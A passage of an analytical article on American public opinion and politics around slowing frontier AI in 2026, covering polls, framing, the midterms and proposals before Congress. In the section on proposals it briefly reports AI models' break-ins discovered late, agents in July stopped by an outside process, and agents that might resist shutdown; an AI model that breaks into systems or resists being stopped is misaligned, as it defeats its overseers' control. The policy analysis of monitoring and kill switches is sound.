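The gap between the parties may have grown, however. YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. Trump had spent part of September attacking people who wanted restrictions, which could have changed some Republicans' minds. But the two pollsters recruit respondents differently, so one pollster repeating the same question would give better evidence of a change. Polls also differ on which age group worries most.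 AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, while Fox News found the opposite.

People who say AI is developing "too fast" may have no opinion about training runs. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very important goal for the government, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), one respondent, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks. Slower frontier development would help him only if automating his job requires models that don't exist yet.

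### How wording changes the answer

Poll results vary much more on the risk of extinction. Politico surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, just after Amodei's essay. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, which add up to the 63% reported in headlines. Two weeks later, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In YouGov's poll around 1 June, only 22% agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence, while 50% disagreed.

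The same person could give all three answers. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone could reasonably tell Politico that the risk is moderate, tell Quinnipiac that they are concerned, and disagree with YouGov's statement, which allows no doubt. YouGov also ran its poll before the July attack, so some people may have become more worried since.

Wording matters just as much when a question mentions falling behind other countries. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause development of more advanced models and 31% wanted to continue. But Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico as finding respondents "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind". The same people answered both questions within three days, so a difference in samples can't explain the results. Many supporters of a pause evidently have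 doubts when they consider that the United States might lose its lead.

Other questions about the race have produced large majorities for caution. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, about eight in ten chose a careful approach and two in ten chose a rapid advance to stay ahead of China. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reported in 2024 that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* described a 2023 poll in which a majority rejected each of five versions of the argument that America should develop such AI before China.

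The AI Policy Institute, which favors more cautious development, commissioned the 2023 and 2024 polls. Its 2024 question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so voters could choose it for national security reasons without having to accept that China would take the lead. Politico's respondents had to consider falling behind, so their answers are a better guide to how the public would react to an actual slowdown.

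AP-NORC asked people to rate the government's goals one at a time. Slightly fewer than half called competition with China highly important, while most said the same of economic growth. The ratings show what people value, but respondents did not have to choose between goals.

Growth has general appeal, but the promise of economic benefits from AI is less persuasive. Only 17% of YouGov's respondents expected AI's effects on the economy to be mostly or entirely positive, while 41% expected them to be mostly or entirely negative. Still, many Americans apparently look forward to what AI will do, even though they want it to arrive more slowly. In the same sample, 65% agreed with a statement adapted from Google's Sundar Pichai that AI will open up new ways of doing things that people cannot yet imagine, and 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, so at least 30% must have held both views (65 + 65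 − 100).

### The words each side uses

Insiders who want a slowdown mostly use the word "pacing", which appeared in the employees' letter of July 2026. It implies that development will continue, so it sounds less drastic than "pause", the word used in the 2023 open letter. Irreplaceable, which wants all frontier development to stop, also calls its goal a pause, which makes a halt sound temporary.

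Both sides compare AI to a car. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, said on 15 September that "we need to pump the brakes until we have rules in place", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. On 26 September, Trump promised that America would not be putting on brakes. A politician can support "guardrails" and full speed at once, because a guardrail keeps a car on the road without slowing it down. But Trump had rejected even guardrails on 14 September, writing that the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president, as Edelson reported.

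Trump's adviser David Sacks has dismissed the insiders' concerns as "doomerism", according to Kelly and Feng's *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?* (2026). The word describes a person's outlook and gives no reason to think their predictions are wrong. Trump has made a more specific claim, which future events could at least prove wrong. In a September phone call to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, he said that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

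Trump also wrote on 14 September, "Whoever wins AI — wins!" This assumes that AI development has an end point and that a rival is trying to reach it first. Emily Feng, NPR's White House correspondent, questioned the second assumption in an interview three days later. She said that Chinese planning documents show that China wants to develop and apply AI quickly, but that it arguably has no interest in building a model that could destroy humanity. In its headline for the interview, NPR asked whether winning or safety mattered more, presenting the two as alternatives.

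Some supporters of safeguards also talk about winning. Mint quotes Amy Kremer, chair of the advocacy group Humans First, as saying that if America wants to lead the world on AI, "we have to put national security at the top". This argument may appeal more to Trump's voters than a warning about extinction would.

The government's new official name for AI is "super intelligence", so a voter who hears that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence could think he wants to ban chatbots. Pollsters who use the term will have to define it, or respondents will understand it in different ways.

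### Taking the warnings outside the industry

In the autumn of 2026, insiders presented their case to several public bodies. Hinton briefed members of Congress, and Altman and Amodei spoke to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. On 5 October, the New York City Council held a hearing on AI safety, where current and recently departed employees of AI companies testified. A photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows a small group outside City Hall before the hearing, holding signs in favor of restrictions.

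Of these bodies, only Congress can pass a law that binds every American AI company. The United States can veto any binding Security Council resolution, and Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. A city council can put testimony on the public record and make rules for its own departments, but it has little power over how companies train their models.

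Insiders also took part in the Pro-Human Assembly, a forum in Washington on 15 September. Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, headlined it, although they disagree about most other things. Sanders complained there that a handful of very rich people were making nearly all the decisions about AI, and the poll for Bores's organization suggests that voters in both parties agree. The complaint applies to Amodei and Altman as much as to executives who oppose a slowdown, which may be one reason for insiders to ask for a law instead of an agreement among themselves.

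### The midterm elections

On 3 November the Republicans lost both the House and the Senate. They also lost statewide offices in states such as Texas, Kansas and South Carolina, where Democrats hadn't won them in decades, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). In September, Edelson had called fears about AI a burning issue in the campaign.

Little evidence suggests that those fears decided the result. In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of Ross Douthat's interview with President Trump*, Trump blamed the war in Iran, gasoline prices and a dislike of Israel, and said that voters also disliked some Republican candidates. He has an interest in explaining the defeat without faulting his other policies. But the poll that ranked AI last among 13 issues came from an organization that wants AI to matter to voters and so had no reason to understate its importance.

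Voters who did care about AI had no obvious party to support. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of the issue.

Data centers probably mattered more, since they were a prominent issue in several major races. YouGov found that 60% of Americans, including 52% of Republicans, would oppose one in their own community. People often object because of electricity prices and water supplies, and they can vote against a data center without having any view on alignment. Even a race decided by data centers would therefore be weak evidence of support for pacing.

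Both sides also spent money. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that favors light regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. These early sums don't cover the whole campaign.

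Bores was one of the AI industry's top targets when he ran for Congress in New York, and he lost. The industry's donors wanted him to lose, but he might have lost without their spending. To measure the effect of that spending, researchers would have to compare many races with similar candidates but different amounts of industry spending.

The dispute divides each party. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 44% told Politico they wanted a pause and 40% wanted development to continue, so the president's opposition to a slowdown doesn't have clear majority support even among his own voters. Some Republicans in Congress have joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI down, while others, such as Senator Rand Paul, object to regulating the industry as a whole. Among those who voted against Trump, 58% favored a pause and 28% opposed one. Elected Democrats mostly want more regulation but haven't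 agreed on what it should contain, and few have endorsed anything as strict as the ban proposed by Sanders, an independent who votes with them.

Whatever caused the Democratic election victories, they and growing public concern have made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

### Trump's limit on guardrails

Three days after the elections, the journalist Ross Douthat interviewed Trump for the CBS program *60 Minutes*. Douthat asked whether the United States should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China. Trump said the risks were manageable and added, "I don't mind guardrails," according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He was willing to work on them with Democrats, but he didn't want rules that would put the country in "a deep second position" behind China.

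Trump added that China has no guardrails. This claim is wrong about AI products, which China regulates closely, but closer to the truth about the development of new models.

Taken literally, Trump's limit would allow quite a lot. A six-week delay would use up at most a quarter of a six-month lead. A one-year halt could put the United States well behind, which he would surely call too far. Most of the insiders' proposals fall between those two cases. However, Trump didn't say which guardrails he would accept, and in September he had counted himself as a guardrail.

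### The proposals before Congress

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Any bill that the old Congress has not passed by then lapses, and a member would have to introduce it again. Most of the proposals of December 2026 are therefore preparation for the next Congress. WPXI lists the leading ideas:

- federal safety standards for AI systems;
- continuous independent evaluation of frontier models;
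- mandatory reporting of incidents;
- transparency rules for high-risk models;
- a "kill switch" that would let certain companies stop their systems after a breach.

None of these would by itself limit how quickly a company may develop AI, though federal standards could if they included something like Amodei's waiting period. The rest mostly concern what the government and outsiders know about a model, and whether its developer can stop it.

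Mandatory evaluation would make a voluntary part of the September accord a legal requirement. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, says oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. If she is right, a law requiring only one test before release would soon be inadequate, which is a reason to make evaluation continuous.

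A duty to report incidents helps only if companies notice them. OpenAI and Anthropic were both slow to discover their models' break-ins, so they could have reported nothing for weeks without breaking a simple reporting rule. To prevent this, the law would also have to require companies to monitor their models.

The kill switch has a similar weakness. An outside process probably stopped most of the July agents easily, but no person was watching closely enough to stop them earlier. A switch would be more useful against an agent that resisted being shut down, but it couldn't stop a stolen model or an open-weight model running on someone else's computers. Rand Paul blocked a kill-switch bill in September, arguing that Congress should not regulate an entire industry this way.

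Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence goes much further. In early December he told the Senate it was "insane" to keep building a technology that many experts say nobody can control. The bill may make mandatory testing look moderate.

Polls suggest that the moderate ideas would be popular. Quinnipiac found that 86% of people support independent safety standards for AI companies, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% think the government has done too little to regulate AI. But 63% of voters told Fox News in early 2026 that they lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate it properly. Opponents of a specific bill can appeal to that doubt, even among people who want rules.

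Senator Elizabeth Warren wants Congress to rely less on the companies' assurances. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang about a security scandal that had raised fears of advanced Nvidia chips reaching China. Warren said his conduct showed why Congress had to pass laws. Chip exports are a separate issue from model safety, but Huang also signed the September accord, which depends on companies keeping their promises.

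Democrats will need Republican support, and probably Trump's signature, to pass even a popular law. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

### Whether federal law should override state law

Lawmakers also disagree about preemption. Suppose that a federal law gives companies 30 days to report an incident, while a state gives them 15. If the federal law sets only a minimum, companies in that state must still report within 15 days. If it preempts the state law, they have 30 days everywhere. (The numbers are illustrative.)

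Democrats could also offer preemption in return for votes. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that they look for ways to align their bills with the White House's March framework, which includes preemption. He adds that it may be hard to do this and still convince constituents that a bill deals with all their concerns. Many Democrats could accept the framework's goals on children and electricity costs, but anyone who worries about frontier models will find its limits on state regulation of AI development harder to accept.

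The value of such a trade depends on what the federal law would require. California and New York already have laws on frontier models, so a weak federal law that overrode them could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. A strong one could cover companies in every state and spare them conflicting rules. Purser thinks the growing number of state laws puts pressure on Congress to act, and she sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. Lawmakers also haven't decided whether to create a Senate committee for AI, and that decision could determine who negotiates the deal.

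### The campaign for a halt

Irreplaceable began its campaign for a halt in early December. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, expects more Republicans to support limits as voters pressure them. He thinks that once the case for unrestricted development loses support, it will "break dramatically".

Irreplaceable takes as its model the nuclear freeze campaign, which had mixed results. In the early 1980s the campaign won most of the state referendums it fought, and in 1983 the House passed a nonbinding resolution in its favor. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to the freeze, though the movement probably added to the pressure for later arms control treaties.

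The freeze movement also asked both superpowers to stop together. A law that halted frontier development would bind companies in the United States but not their competitors in China. The 48% who told Politico they wanted a pause are a large potential base for the Irreplaceable campaign, but its opponents will want to ask them whether they would still support a pause if China kept developing frontier AI.
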